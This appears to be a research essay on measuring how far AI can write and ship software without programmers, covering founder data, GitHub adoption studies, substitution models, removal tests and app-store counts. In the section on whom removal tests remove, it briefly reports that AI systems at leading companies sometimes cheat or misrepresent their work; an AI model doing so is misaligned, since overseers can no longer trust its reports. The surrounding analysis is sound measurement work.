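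| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Firms founded by programmers | 90 | 90 |
| Of these, survivors (half) | 45 | 45 |
| Firms founded by non-programmers | 10 | 110 |
| Of these, survivors (a tenth) | 1 | 11 |
| Non-programmers' share of survivors | 1 of 46, or 2% | 11 of 56, or 20% |

The share rises about ninefold, although no non-programmer's firm has become any likelier to last. To see why, let *N* be the number of firms each group founds and *s* the fraction that survive. The ratio of non-programmers' surviving firms to programmers' is

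(*N*₀ / *N*₁) × (*s*₀ / *s*₁),

where 0 stands for non-programmers and 1 for programmers. In the example the first factor grows elevenfold and the second stays at one fifth. Publishing the two factors separately would remove the confusion.

Suppose that non-programmers still start only 10 firms, but 5 survive instead of 1. Their share of survivors would be 5 of 50, or 10%. That is half the share in the first case, but much better evidence that they can keep software running.

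AI may still have caused some of the 100 newcomers to start firms, by doing the programming for people who had had an idea for years but no way to build it. Others may have started because they lost a job or saw a friend do it. Asking new founders what had stopped them earlier would help to separate these groups. Ten more working firms now exist without a programmer among their founders, and a constant survival rate is respectable if the newcomers were less committed than the original ten.

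There has been a similar surge of entrants among solo founders. Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, analysed 160,143 launches on Product Hunt. From 2022 to 2025, solo launches grew nearly 90% more than team launches. But the share of solo products updated within a year fell from 4.9% to 3%, and teams' share of each day's top ten launches rose from 50% to 53%.

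That study counts an update only when a founder posts on Product Hunt again, so a founder who improves an app without posting counts as inactive. Revenue data show a similar pattern, though. Carey reports that the median solo startup on Stripe Atlas earned 23% less in its first six months in 2025 than a year earlier, while revenue for the top tenth rose 19%. Many more people seem to be trying, with weaker results in the middle and better ones at the top.

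A firm's survival is an imperfect test of AI autonomy because most firms need customers more than they need better code. A non-programmer's app can work perfectly and still fail because nobody wants it. Researchers should record why firms close and whether their software still worked when they did.

### Contractors, friends and early hires

A founder who can't code can pay a programmer. Stripe defines a solo founder as someone without co-founders, so a solo founder can still have employees and freelancers. Carey quotes one founder who says that the strongest solo founders extend themselves "through great hires, advisors, and founder networks". A friend who spends an evening fixing the login page won't appear in any company record, even though that help may be the reason the product works.

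Startups also tend to hire programmers early. Shad reports in Carta's *Is AI taking out engineering jobs?* that engineers make up half of new hires at the median AI startup at the seed stage, the first substantial round of investment, compared with a quarter at other startups. *AI-Native Firms*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, finds that firms built around AI are 25% smaller than comparable startups but have a 13% greater share of engineers. A very small team may consist almost entirely of programmers.

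Cao and Bhatia describe how founders often start on a platform that generates the app for them, then move the code elsewhere when it becomes too tangled to change, too slow for a growing number of users or unable to meet security rules. Human developers often take over at that point. It therefore matters when a firm is assessed, because one with no programmers at its first sale could be relying on them by its first anniversary.

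The use of contractors can also obscure AI progress. If a non-programmer would have paid a freelancer $20,000 to build an app in 2022 but uses an AI agent in 2026, AI has replaced the freelancer's skill, yet the founder measure doesn't change because the founder is a non-programmer in both years. Researchers should ask each firm how many hours of outside programming it used, including unpaid help. A fall in those hours among firms with similar products would be stronger evidence of AI progress than a change in who founds them.

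### No-code platforms and products that are barely software

Non-programmers were founding online businesses well before coding agents existed. Since the early 2010s, people have been able to assemble web apps by dragging and dropping ready-made parts, and Shopify lets merchants run an online shop with little or no coding. According to Cao and Bhatia, these older tools restrict users to templates and preset workflows. Users can't inspect the code, change it or move it to another platform.

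The baseline for the founder measure is therefore well above zero, and some of its growth could come from better templates. It is hard to tell from outside whether a founder used the old tools or the new ones. Cao and Bhatia counted products hosted on builder platforms and found that the number tripled in late 2022, levelled off and then rose sharply from early 2024. But their list includes the AI builder Lovable, the drag-and-drop builder Bubble and Vercel, which many professional programmers use. Several older builders have since added AI features. Cao and Bhatia also note that AI coding often leaves no obvious trace in a finished website, so researchers would have to ask founders what they used.

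Some firms have a website or app that matters little to what they sell. A consultancy needs only a page with its contact details, and a newsletter business can run on somebody else's publishing tool. One way to tell how much a firm's own software matters is to ask what customers would still pay for without it. Skittenz would still have all its products to sell, while the maker of the customer-management app would have none.

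Products built on AI models are harder to classify. Carey found that top-earning solo founders were about twice as likely as those with middling earnings to sell a product whose main function depends on such a model. An app that sends a customer's contract to a model and displays the reply may contain very little code, so it counts as software but only as a very small program.

### Investors' tastes and programmers who found firms

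Data on funded startups partly reflect investors' preferences. *VCs Don't Like Solo Founders but Should They* (Walker, 2025) reports that solo founders run 36% of new startups on Carta but receive a disproportionately small share of venture money. If investors decided that AI had made technical partners unnecessary, the share of funded firms run by non-programmers would rise even if the tools had stopped improving.

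Y Combinator seems to have moved the other way. In the winter 2026 batch, roughly one company in five was building something other than traditional software, and Chepenko describes the founders as younger and more technical than before. A low share of non-programmers in that batch would mostly reflect a preference for difficult engineering. Cao and Bhatia's funding results are similarly ambiguous. AI raised the chance of getting venture capital by 1.4 percentage points more for founders from computing jobs than for others. Those founders could have used the tools better, or investors could have trusted them more.

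Programmers are also founding more firms. Data from the venture firm SignalFire in IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard* show that graduates of the top 20 American computer science programmes were twice as likely to be founders in 2025 as in 2022. A weak job market may be one reason. Learning News' *US data shows sharp rise in early-career entrepreneurship* reports that the share of American job switchers who became entrepreneurs reached a seven-year high as hiring cooled.

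The share of surviving firms founded by non-programmers can stay flat while the number of these firms grows. If their surviving firms go from 5 to 10 while programmers' go from 45 to 90, the share stays at 10%, although twice as many people are running software firms without being able to code. The number of these firms is therefore a better measure of growth among non-programmers than the share.

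### Building the measure from career profiles

Researchers already have most of what they need to create a yearly series on founders' coding experience. Revelio Labs' *Who Is Building Europe's Unicorns* matched the founders of 290 highly valued European companies to their work histories from before founding, and Cao and Bhatia did the same for the founders behind ordinary product launches. To build the series, researchers would start with all new products or incorporations in each quarter, keep only the small software firms, and look up the jobs and degrees each founder had before the firm began.

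Job titles can mislead. "Engineer" covers people who design bridges, and "CEO" covers people who joined an established company. To avoid the second problem, Yan and Zhou ignored founder titles at firms that were at least five years old when the person joined. Keyword lists will miss self-taught programmers, so researchers should also give a short coding test to a random sample of the apparent non-programmers.

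Missing profiles are a bigger obstacle. Suppose researchers can match the founders of only 33 firms in 100, roughly the rate that Bena and colleagues achieved, and 8 of those firms have no founder who can code. The matched firms alone give an estimate of 24%. But the true share of firms without such a founder would be 8% if all 67 unmatched firms had a founder who can code, and 75% if none did. People who have never worked in technology may be less likely to have a detailed profile, so the unmatched firms probably aren't a random sample. Contacting even a few dozen of the unmatched founders would narrow the range considerably.

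App-building platforms such as Lovable or Replit could use the same method, asking customers about their coding experience and finding out a year later whose products still had paying users. Such a survey could directly track survival among non-programmers, but it couldn't give non-programmers' share of all new firms because it would cover only people who chose the platform.

One advantage of career profiles over a new survey is that they cover earlier years. Researchers could use them to extend the series back to 2019 and find out how many non-programmers ran small software firms with no-code tools and hired help before AI could write an app for them.

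## The marginal effect of AI on code production

Firms without programmers show directly what AI can do without them, but most software comes from firms that employ plenty. For those firms, researchers can estimate the marginal effect of AI or of a programmer. People use the term for three different quantities:

- the effect of giving a developer an AI tool
- the effect of adding more AI to a team that already uses it
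- the loss from removing a programmer

Only the loss from removing a programmer bears directly on autonomy. Imagine two firms that each employ ten programmers:

| Features shipped a month | Firm where AI can work alone | Firm where AI needs programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten programmers, no AI | 40 | 40 |
| Ten programmers with AI | 80 | 80 |
| Ten programmers with twice as much AI | 84 | 84 |
| Nine programmers with AI | 79 | 72 |
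| No programmers, with AI | 70 | 0 |

AI doubles output at both firms, and doubling the amount of AI adds another 5%. But losing one programmer reduces output by one feature a month at one firm and by eight at the other.

Let *F*(*P*, *A*) be the output of a team with *P* programmers and an amount *A* of AI. Giving the team AI multiplies its output by *F*(*P*, *A*) / *F*(*P*, 0), and doubling the AI multiplies it by *F*(*P*, 2*A*) / *F*(*P*, *A*). Autonomy concerns *F*(0, *A*), the output with no programmers, which appears in neither ratio when *P* > 0.

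Programmers also make many decisions that require no programming skill, so a firm that dismissed them would lose more than their programming. The cleanest test would instead replace each programmer with a non-programmer who knows the product equally well.

### What happened when GitHub developers adopted AI

The best evidence on the effect of giving developers AI tools comes from Demirer and colleagues, who studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They combined public records of coding activity with internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

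They first worked out when each person adopted a tool, using Copilot's subscription and usage records for some of the dates. For Claude Code, they looked for each developer's first commit of an instruction file that the tool reads automatically. Codex labels the branches it creates, so its first pull request for each developer was easy to find.

Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks and who also opened a pull request on the matching date. They did this because people often try a new tool just before a busy stretch of work, so simply comparing their output before and after adoption would be misleading.

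The comparison data for each developer who adopted AI come from a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately, and comparing adopters with them would understate AI's effect. For example, a developer who first used Claude Code in August 2025 is matched with data from August 2024.

Demirer and colleagues then divided each person's weekly output by their pre-adoption average and tracked the gap within each pair for 30 weeks. Output jumps while people experiment with a new tool, so the main estimates use weeks 21 to 30. Before adoption, the two groups' output followed nearly the same trend.

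As a further check, they ran the same analysis on two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines). Commits spiked briefly with both. GitHub Pro had no lasting effect, but the increase with Docker settled at 23%, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside a developer. Docker may itself make people more productive, so 23% is a rough upper limit on the increase that could come from people adopting tools at busy times.

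The timing also suggests that AI caused the gains. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gains levelled off in mid-2025 and then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 was released in November.

The effects shrink at almost every step from writing code to releasing it:

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agent alongside a person | Agent that returns when done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
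| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 31% |

Demirer and colleagues put the total increases at about 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Developers who use all three kinds of tool change about 17 times as many lines of code but publish only 1.3 times as many releases. To get the totals, the researchers added separate estimates. They measured autocomplete's effect on people who adopted it in 2022 and the agents' effects on people who adopted them in 2025.

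Agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates line counts, but that can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases. Public GitHub as a whole shows a similar pattern. Merged pull requests and new projects both rose above their earlier trends in 2025, and pull requests rose further.

Less active developers gained more in percentage terms. With agents that work alongside a person, the least active quarter made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. But the least active had averaged only 0.4 commits a week, so they gained less than one commit a week, while the most active gained about 13. The headline figures average everyone's percentage change, which gives an occasional contributor as much weight as a full-time one. Low activity on public GitHub doesn't imply low skill, since an expert may do most of their work in private.

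The release figures deserve more caution than the rest. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change only for people who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, about 2,800 of the 17,300 Claude Code adopters. The figure therefore leaves out people who published their first program thanks to AI, who would be among the most interesting cases for measuring autonomy. The increase also varied by tool, from 29% among Claude Code adopters to almost nothing among adopters of Codex or of GitHub's own synchronous agent.

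A release can also contain more than it used to. A project that publishes an update every month will have twelve releases a year, however much its developers add to each one.

### Why releases rose less than code

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by treating code and human effort as complementary inputs. Someone still has to combine the code into a sensible change, check it and decide whether it is ready for users. If AI produces much more code but people have no more time for those steps, most of the extra code won't reach users.

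The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. A value near zero means that production needs both, as a pair of shoes needs a left and a right. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one step and the human effort at the next.

A simplified version with a single step shows how strong a limit this is. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort needed to turn it into finished software, with equal weight on each:

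Output = (0.5 × *X*⁻³ + 0.5 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. When *X* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. If AI doubles the code, *X*⁻³ falls to 1/8, the sum in brackets falls to 0.5625, and output rises to 1.21. If AI makes code unlimited, the first term falls to zero and output reaches only 1.26.

| Code | Human effort | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
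| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2.52 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.63 |

Once code is abundant, output depends entirely on human effort.

This is a one-layer illustration, not their full model, which links five such steps between lines of code and releases. The version that best fits the autocomplete data puts a weight of 0.75 on what arrives from the previous step and 0.25 on human effort, so the limit at any one step is about 1.59. But the gain shrinks again at each step. If a 228% rise in lines of code passes through all five, the formula gives:

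| | Predicted rise | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9.1% | 10.2% |

Replacing the 228% with an unlimited amount of code raises the last prediction from 9.1% to only 9.5%.

Even an AI that needed no programmer to write or correct its code would therefore increase releases only slightly, about as much as the autocomplete of 2022 did, if people still did everything else at their old pace. The number of new apps in the main app stores has also grown less than coding activity. Slow growth in releases is thus weak evidence that AI still needs help with programming.

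Agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the increase possible in the calibrated model for a tool that only wrote code. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help directly with later steps, such as preparing pull requests.

The model is limited as a guide to autonomy, partly because it doesn't separate human effort that requires programming skill from effort that doesn't. If most of the remaining effort is work such as checking the wording of a text message, AI could have a low elasticity with human effort and still need no programming skill.

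It also holds effort at the later steps fixed, although developers who write less code have more time to review it. Doubling effort at those steps would double the limit in the one-layer example to 2.52.

The limit also depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights, unlimited code doubles output at an elasticity of 0.5 and multiplies it by eight at 0.75. At 1 or above, output has no limit. Demirer and colleagues chose two parameters to fit five data points from an early tool, and they describe the exercise as suggestive.

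The formula's main limitation is that it can't predict what would happen without people. At any elasticity below 1, setting *H* to zero makes output zero, whatever the AI can do. This result comes from the formula's mathematical form, and the data can't confirm or refute it because every developer in the data was still working.

### Inferring research uplift from the volume of code

In July 2026, Kwa used a similar formula in a note for METR to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers at Anthropic. Kwa started from Anthropic's own figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with them.

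Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't help with the other half of their work, and that new code is as valuable as old code. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work is 1, uplift equals the growth factor in code raised to the power of coding's share of time. For an eightfold increase in code, that is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

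Nobody knows the true elasticity, but it turns out to make little difference:

| Elasticity | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

When code and other work complement each other, researchers spend less time coding once it becomes quick. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would also have freed many hours for other work. When code can replace other work, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup can explain the same eightfold rise. The two effects roughly cancel out because the rise is close to 7.4, the value at which the formula is least sensitive to the elasticity.

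Kwa considers an elasticity below 0.5 implausible because it would mean coding was more than 23 times faster and took up less than 17% of researchers' time. At the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, coding would have to be about 270 times faster under Kwa's equations. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Demirer and colleagues looked at successive steps in making software and held later effort fixed, while Kwa looked at different parts of a researcher's job and let researchers shift time between them.

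The assumption that new code is as good as old code is the weakest part of the calculation. In METR's first developer trial, completed pull requests contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when developers could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to about 4.4. In a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code, this correction lowers the uplift from between 2.33 and 2.66 to between 1.84 and 2.08.

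Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and then to 8 times. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem to write much wordier code.

Barely useful code is harder to correct for. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Nobody would have done either by hand. If people allocate their time sensibly, someone who chooses to produce such code 25 times faster than by hand must think each line worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as a line of the ordinary code they could have written in that time. But people may write code with AI because they enjoy it, and then this lower limit doesn't hold.

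Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. AI research also needs computing power, so its overall pace would rise by less. Under one rule of thumb that Kwa cites, an uplift of 2.83 makes research and development 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

This method carefully estimates uplift from a count of lines, but like other measures of experts' uplift, it is a poor measure of autonomy. Code per contributor could even fall as AI became more autonomous. For example, if AI enabled salespeople at Anthropic to merge a little code each, they would count as contributors and lower the amount per person.

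### Adding more AI to a team that already uses it

The gain from adding a second AI tool may differ from the gain from the first. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, studied open-source projects that began accepting pull requests from agents, mostly in mid-2025. They separated 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI use from 117 whose developers already had AI in their code editors, and matched both groups with similar projects.

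| Change after agents arrived | No earlier AI | AI already in the editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

Projects that already used AI produced only about 3% more, and their code still became more complicated. But there were few of these projects, and the uncertainty range runs from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 23%. These projects were also much more popular, averaging over 8,000 stars compared with about 1,500 for the others. Large projects review changes more strictly, so their size could explain the difference in output just as well as their earlier use of AI. The data end in November 2025, just as agents were becoming dependable.

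The more recent JetBrains data also suggest diminishing returns, since doubling token use went with only about 10% more commits.

Leading AI companies have added far more AI than that. OpenAI says its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, and Anthropic says Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*).

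If sessions wait for people 80% of the time, an infinitely fast model would make each one finish only 1.25 times as fast, while instant replies from people would make it finish five times as fast. People therefore appear to be the bottleneck, though they aren't necessarily wasting time while a session is idle. Someone who runs five sessions, each active a fifth of the time, has on average one agent working at any moment and may be fully occupied with replies.

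Neither company reports what the agents are waiting for. They could be waiting for someone to approve a plan, which might need no programming skill, or to answer a question about a failing test, which might need a lot. Extra AI would add little output in either case, so its effect is almost no evidence of whether programmers are necessary.

### Removing the programmers

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines one of the group's main milestones, the "automated coder", as an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The AI working alone would be at least as productive as the company's human coders working without any AI.

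The project may use no more than 5% of its computing power to run this AI, because an AI that needed most of the company's chips to do the coding would leave too few for research.

The AI Futures Project's later *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposes a different removal test in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if dismissing all technical staff at the leading AI company would slow progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%, a threshold Cotra calls arbitrary.

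The tests sound alike but compare different things. Suppose a company's coders produce 100 units of work without AI, AI alone produces 110, and the two together produce 1,000. AI alone produces more than people alone, so it counts as an automated coder. But without its coders, the company would lose 89% of its output, so the AI would be far from passing a test like Cotra's.

Cotra also names three points on the way from no autonomy to complete autonomy. In the earlier notation, with *P* as the people removed, they fit together with the two tests like this:

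| Threshold | Condition |
|---|---|
| Adequacy: AI alone makes at least some progress | *F*(0, *A*) > 0 |
| Parity, which corresponds to the automated coder | *F*(0, *A*) ≥ *F*(*P*, 0) |
| Cotra's "full automation" | *F*(0, *A*) > 0.75 × *F*(*P*, *A*) |
| Supremacy: people only get in the way | *F*(0, *A*) > *F*(*P*, *A*) |

Measuring how much a company depends on AI doesn't show how much it depends on people, because it can depend heavily on both. Cotra's example is farming. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, and by 100% without people, because nobody would be there to operate the machines. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines need each other. Likewise, a software company could be unable to compete without AI and unable to ship anything without programmers.

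When Cotra wrote the post, AI had probably not reached even adequacy in AI research. Cotra wasn't sure, but expected that agents left to themselves would get badly stuck and stop making progress within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* suggests they might do better, because most large software projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work could divide a project of any size among themselves and keep going, provided they kept good enough records.

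That argument is strongest for projects that can be split into independent parts. In a large old program, a few weeks' work can depend on a decision someone made years ago and never wrote down. Agents would have to notice that they needed to know about that decision, and then discover it.

### Whom the tests remove

The meaning of "remove all human coders" depends on what a coder does, and participants in the online discussion *Are we in a coding overhang?* disagreed about that. One engineer writes perhaps 1% of their code by hand but still chooses the overall design and corrects Claude Code when it takes a shortcut instead of fixing the underlying problem. Another participant used "coder" to mean only the job of writing the code.

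If "coders" means only the people who type code, some companies could remove them today with little effect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some staff at leading AI companies delegate all their coding to AI. It also says that the systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work and can't complete some tasks, so people have to step in. Removing the people who steer and correct agents would be a much harder test of AI than removing the people who type code.

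A middle reading would remove everyone whose main job is engineering but keep the managers and researchers, many of whom can program at an AI company. If they took over the engineers' corrections, output would be maintained even if AI had not become more autonomous. A test of autonomy therefore has to bar everyone who can program from reading or repairing the code, whatever their job title.

Cotra's version avoids most of this problem by removing all technical staff, but they include the people who decide which experiments to run. If progress then stopped, the cause could be poor research judgement rather than poor programming, so a failed test would be weak evidence of whether AI could build a booking system on its own.

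People also differ over whom the automated coder test compares the remaining AI with. The definition uses engineers who have no AI for coding, but someone might imagine today's engineers, who already use agents and so set a higher bar.

### Forecasting the removal test from uplift

Nobody has run either test, so the AI Futures Project estimates the date from other data. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead adopted coding uplift as their preferred indicator. They assume that the gain from AI (uplift minus one) keeps doubling at a steady rate until it reaches the level they associate with an automated coder.

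Kokotajlo's median estimates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the simple version of the method gives a date of about May 2028 for the automated coder.

The method uses the effect of giving programmers AI to estimate how much output would be lost without the programmers. The result depends heavily on how people's work and AI's work combine. If their outputs simply added up, AI alone would match people alone at an uplift of 2, and Kokotajlo's estimate would mean the milestone has already been reached. The forecasters choose a much higher threshold because they expect AI to do most coding tasks very quickly while it still can't do the hardest ones. They therefore expect engineers to be about 20 times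 as productive by the time AI can manage without them. This is reasonable, but the threshold is a judgement that uplift data can't test.

The forecasts have since moved earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's assessment that perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration was due to AI. They now expect a stronger milestone in 2027, the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. This forecast, too, is inferred from the speed of teams that still include people.

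### Natural experiments

Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AI when it could only just manage the work, so AI may cross that first threshold unnoticed. Researchers could still learn something from cases where programmers leave for other reasons.

The most useful cases would be small firms that suddenly lose their only programmer through illness or resignation. Researchers could compare each firm with similar ones that kept their programmer, and then compare recent departures with those before coding agents existed. Suppose releases fell by 90% in the six months after a departure in 2022 but by only 40% in 2026. That would be good evidence that firms had come to depend less on programmers, provided they weren't paying more freelancers to do the missing programmer's work.

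Departures from larger teams are easier to find but harder to interpret. When one of ten programmers leaves, the others can review that person's share of the agents' work, perhaps by working late, so output may hardly change even if losing all ten would make it collapse. Teams that went from two programmers to one, or from one to none, would be more informative.

Layoffs remove more people at once, but they rarely happen at random. A company may dismiss programmers because sales are falling, and then release less software because it has less money. Another may dismiss them because its managers have already seen agents do the work, which would make AI look more autonomous than it is at a typical company. It would be better to study cuts that a parent company imposes equally on all its divisions, because the divisions would lose staff for the same reason but differ in how much they use agents.

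Public holidays are a small, frequent test of whether agents can work without supervision. If a whole team is away and its agents keep producing changes that later pass review, the agents can work alone for a day or two. But programmers may have prepared the instructions beforehand and may correct the results afterwards.

An outage at an AI provider is the reverse experiment, since it removes the AI and leaves the programmers. It helps show what people produce alone, which is one side of the automated coder test. But programmers used to agents may work more slowly during an outage than they would after a few months of practice without them.

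The length of the test also affects the result. Software usually keeps running for a while after its programmers leave, so a one-month test could miss the failures that matter most. But a team that loses its programmers overnight has had no time to write down what they knew or set up agents to replace them, so its early losses could exaggerate how much it needs programmers in the long run.

A company with many similar internal tools could run a randomized experiment, giving half of the tools to non-programmers with agents for six months and leaving the rest with engineers. An engineer would remain on call for emergencies, and the company would record every call, how long the repair took, and whether an agent had already tried and failed to fix the problem.

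## Counting shipped products

Few firms will dismiss their programmers as an experiment, but anyone can count the new software that reaches app stores and other public sites. A product in a store has been through the testing, packaging and release work that holds up so much AI-written code, so a count of products is harder to inflate than a count of lines or commits. The main weakness of this count as a measure of autonomy is that public records rarely show whether a product's maker could program.

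### What counts as shipped

Suppose a dentist who can't code asks an AI agent for an app that reminds patients of their appointments. She might put it on a website, get Apple to list it, persuade another practice to use it, charge for it, or keep it working for a year. People would call the app "shipped" in any of these cases, but each is different evidence about what AI can do.

| Degree | What has happened | What it shows if no programmer helped |
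|---|---|---|
| Released | Someone has made the software available | AI can produce and package a program, which may not work |
| Listed | A store has reviewed and accepted it | The program works well enough for a stranger to try |
| Used | People other than the maker keep using it | It does a job that somebody needs |
| Paid for | Customers have given money for it | The job is worth paying for, or the marketing is good |
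| Maintained | It still works a year later | AI can find and repair faults as well as write code |

Upkeep is the most revealing of these, because it is where non-programmers are most likely to fail. Payment is weaker evidence than it seems, since a well-marketed app can outsell a better one. Products can also skip degrees. The dentist might use a private version every day for years without listing it anywhere, and plenty of free software has a large audience.

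### The missing flood

For most of 2025, even counts of new releases showed little sign of AI. In September, Judge (2025) argued in *Where's the Shovelware?* that if AI made developers as productive as many of them claimed, they would be releasing far more software, much of it bad. Shovelware is software that people turn out cheaply and in bulk. Judge's charts of new releases were "flat at best", and he concluded that nobody was shipping more than before.

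Judge had been an early enthusiast for AI coding until METR reported the slowdown in its first trial. He then timed his own work and found that AI slowed him by a median of 21%. The result was not statistically significant. He estimated that he would need four more months of data just to tell whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down, but a doubling of his speed would already have been obvious.

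The argument assumes that people will use the time they save to make more software. Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026) state this explicitly in *So where are all the AI apps?*, reasoning that the world wants more software, so people will make more of it once it is cheaper to make. But developers might instead improve what they already have, or work less. Flat counts are therefore better evidence against a tenfold gain in productivity than against a 20% gain.

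Searls, in *I've got your shovelware right here*, made two objections. First, much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when Searls thought the tools had become useful, and even by September only early adopters were using them. One manager had told Searls about a team with unlimited access to Anthropic's models in which no developer used it during August. Second, Searls argued that a lack of shovelware can't rule out that some skilled developers have become faster. With about three hours of his own attention, he had just built a small program that would have taken weeks by hand and that he wouldn't otherwise have bothered to write.

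The counts began to rise within months. Santo (2026) had found Judge's question compelling, but reported in February, in *The shovelware cometh*, that "Show HN" posts had more than doubled in a year. In these posts, people present something they have made to readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Malo and colleagues later counted an average of 3,846 a month over the year to autumn 2026, up from 823 in early 2022. The posts also grew from 3.3% to 12.9% of all stories on the site, so the site's growth alone doesn't explain the increase.

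Searls was right about the timing. Judge correctly described the data up to spring 2025, but that data covered the period before agents worked well. The later surge in releases doesn't fully settle the dispute over developers' productivity, because some of the new software may come from people who had never released any before. Those newcomers matter more for measuring autonomy than the developers Judge was writing about.

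### New apps in the App Store

The clearest surge in new products is in Apple's App Store. Two analytics firms, Sensor Tower and Appfigures, estimate the number of new apps. Sensor Tower's figures are reported in The Information and in The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Appfigures published its yearly figures in *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year*.

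| Period | Sensor Tower | Appfigures |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (peak) | about 890,000 | over 1 million |
| 2022 | about 420,000 | 434,000 |
| 2023 | | 424,000 |
| 2024 | about 460,000 | 448,000 |
| 2025 | about 600,000 | 557,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 235,800, up 84% | up 80% |
| First half of 2026 | about 560,000, up about 100% | |

Subtracting the first quarter from the first half leaves about 324,000 new apps in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, so growth was still speeding up. If the second half only matches the first, 2026 will have about 1.1 million new apps, more than either firm's figure for 2016.

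The half-year figures also suggest that the number of new apps was already rising before Judge wrote. A doubling to 560,000 implies about 280,000 new apps in the first half of 2025, roughly a fifth more than in an average half of 2024. That rise is easy to miss on a chart that includes the much higher 2016 peak.

Many reports quote a lower growth figure from Appfigures, 60% for the first quarter of 2026. That figure covers both the App Store and Google Play, the main store for Android phones. According to *The App Store is booming again, and AI may be why* (2026), Appfigures found 80% growth for the App Store alone. This is close to Sensor Tower's 84%.

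The two firms' counts differ more for 2016, by over 110,000 apps. Neither firm has access to Apple's records. MacStories' *App Store Chaos* advises caution because Sensor Tower extrapolates from incomplete data that it collects itself. Apps also disappear from the store, so a firm that missed some before they vanished would undercount the early years. The recent rise is better supported than the exact height of the old peak, because both firms find it, and so do Demirer and colleagues using their own data.

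Apple's totals are much larger because they count submissions. *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026) cites Apple's June statement that developers submit over 1,000 apps every hour. Apfelpatient reports that Apple's reviewers handled more than 200,000 submissions a week over twelve weeks. But Sensor Tower's estimates work out to about 18,000 new apps a week in the first quarter and 25,000 in the second. Roughly nine in ten submissions must therefore be updates, repeat attempts or apps that Apple rejected.

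### Packages for other programmers

Programmers also publish packages, which are bundles of code that other programmers use in their own software. Gallagher and Dimmendaal, writing for the AI company Answer.AI in March 2026, examined PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. They found no obvious rise in new packages since ChatGPT appeared, apart from spikes in a few months caused by spam and malware.

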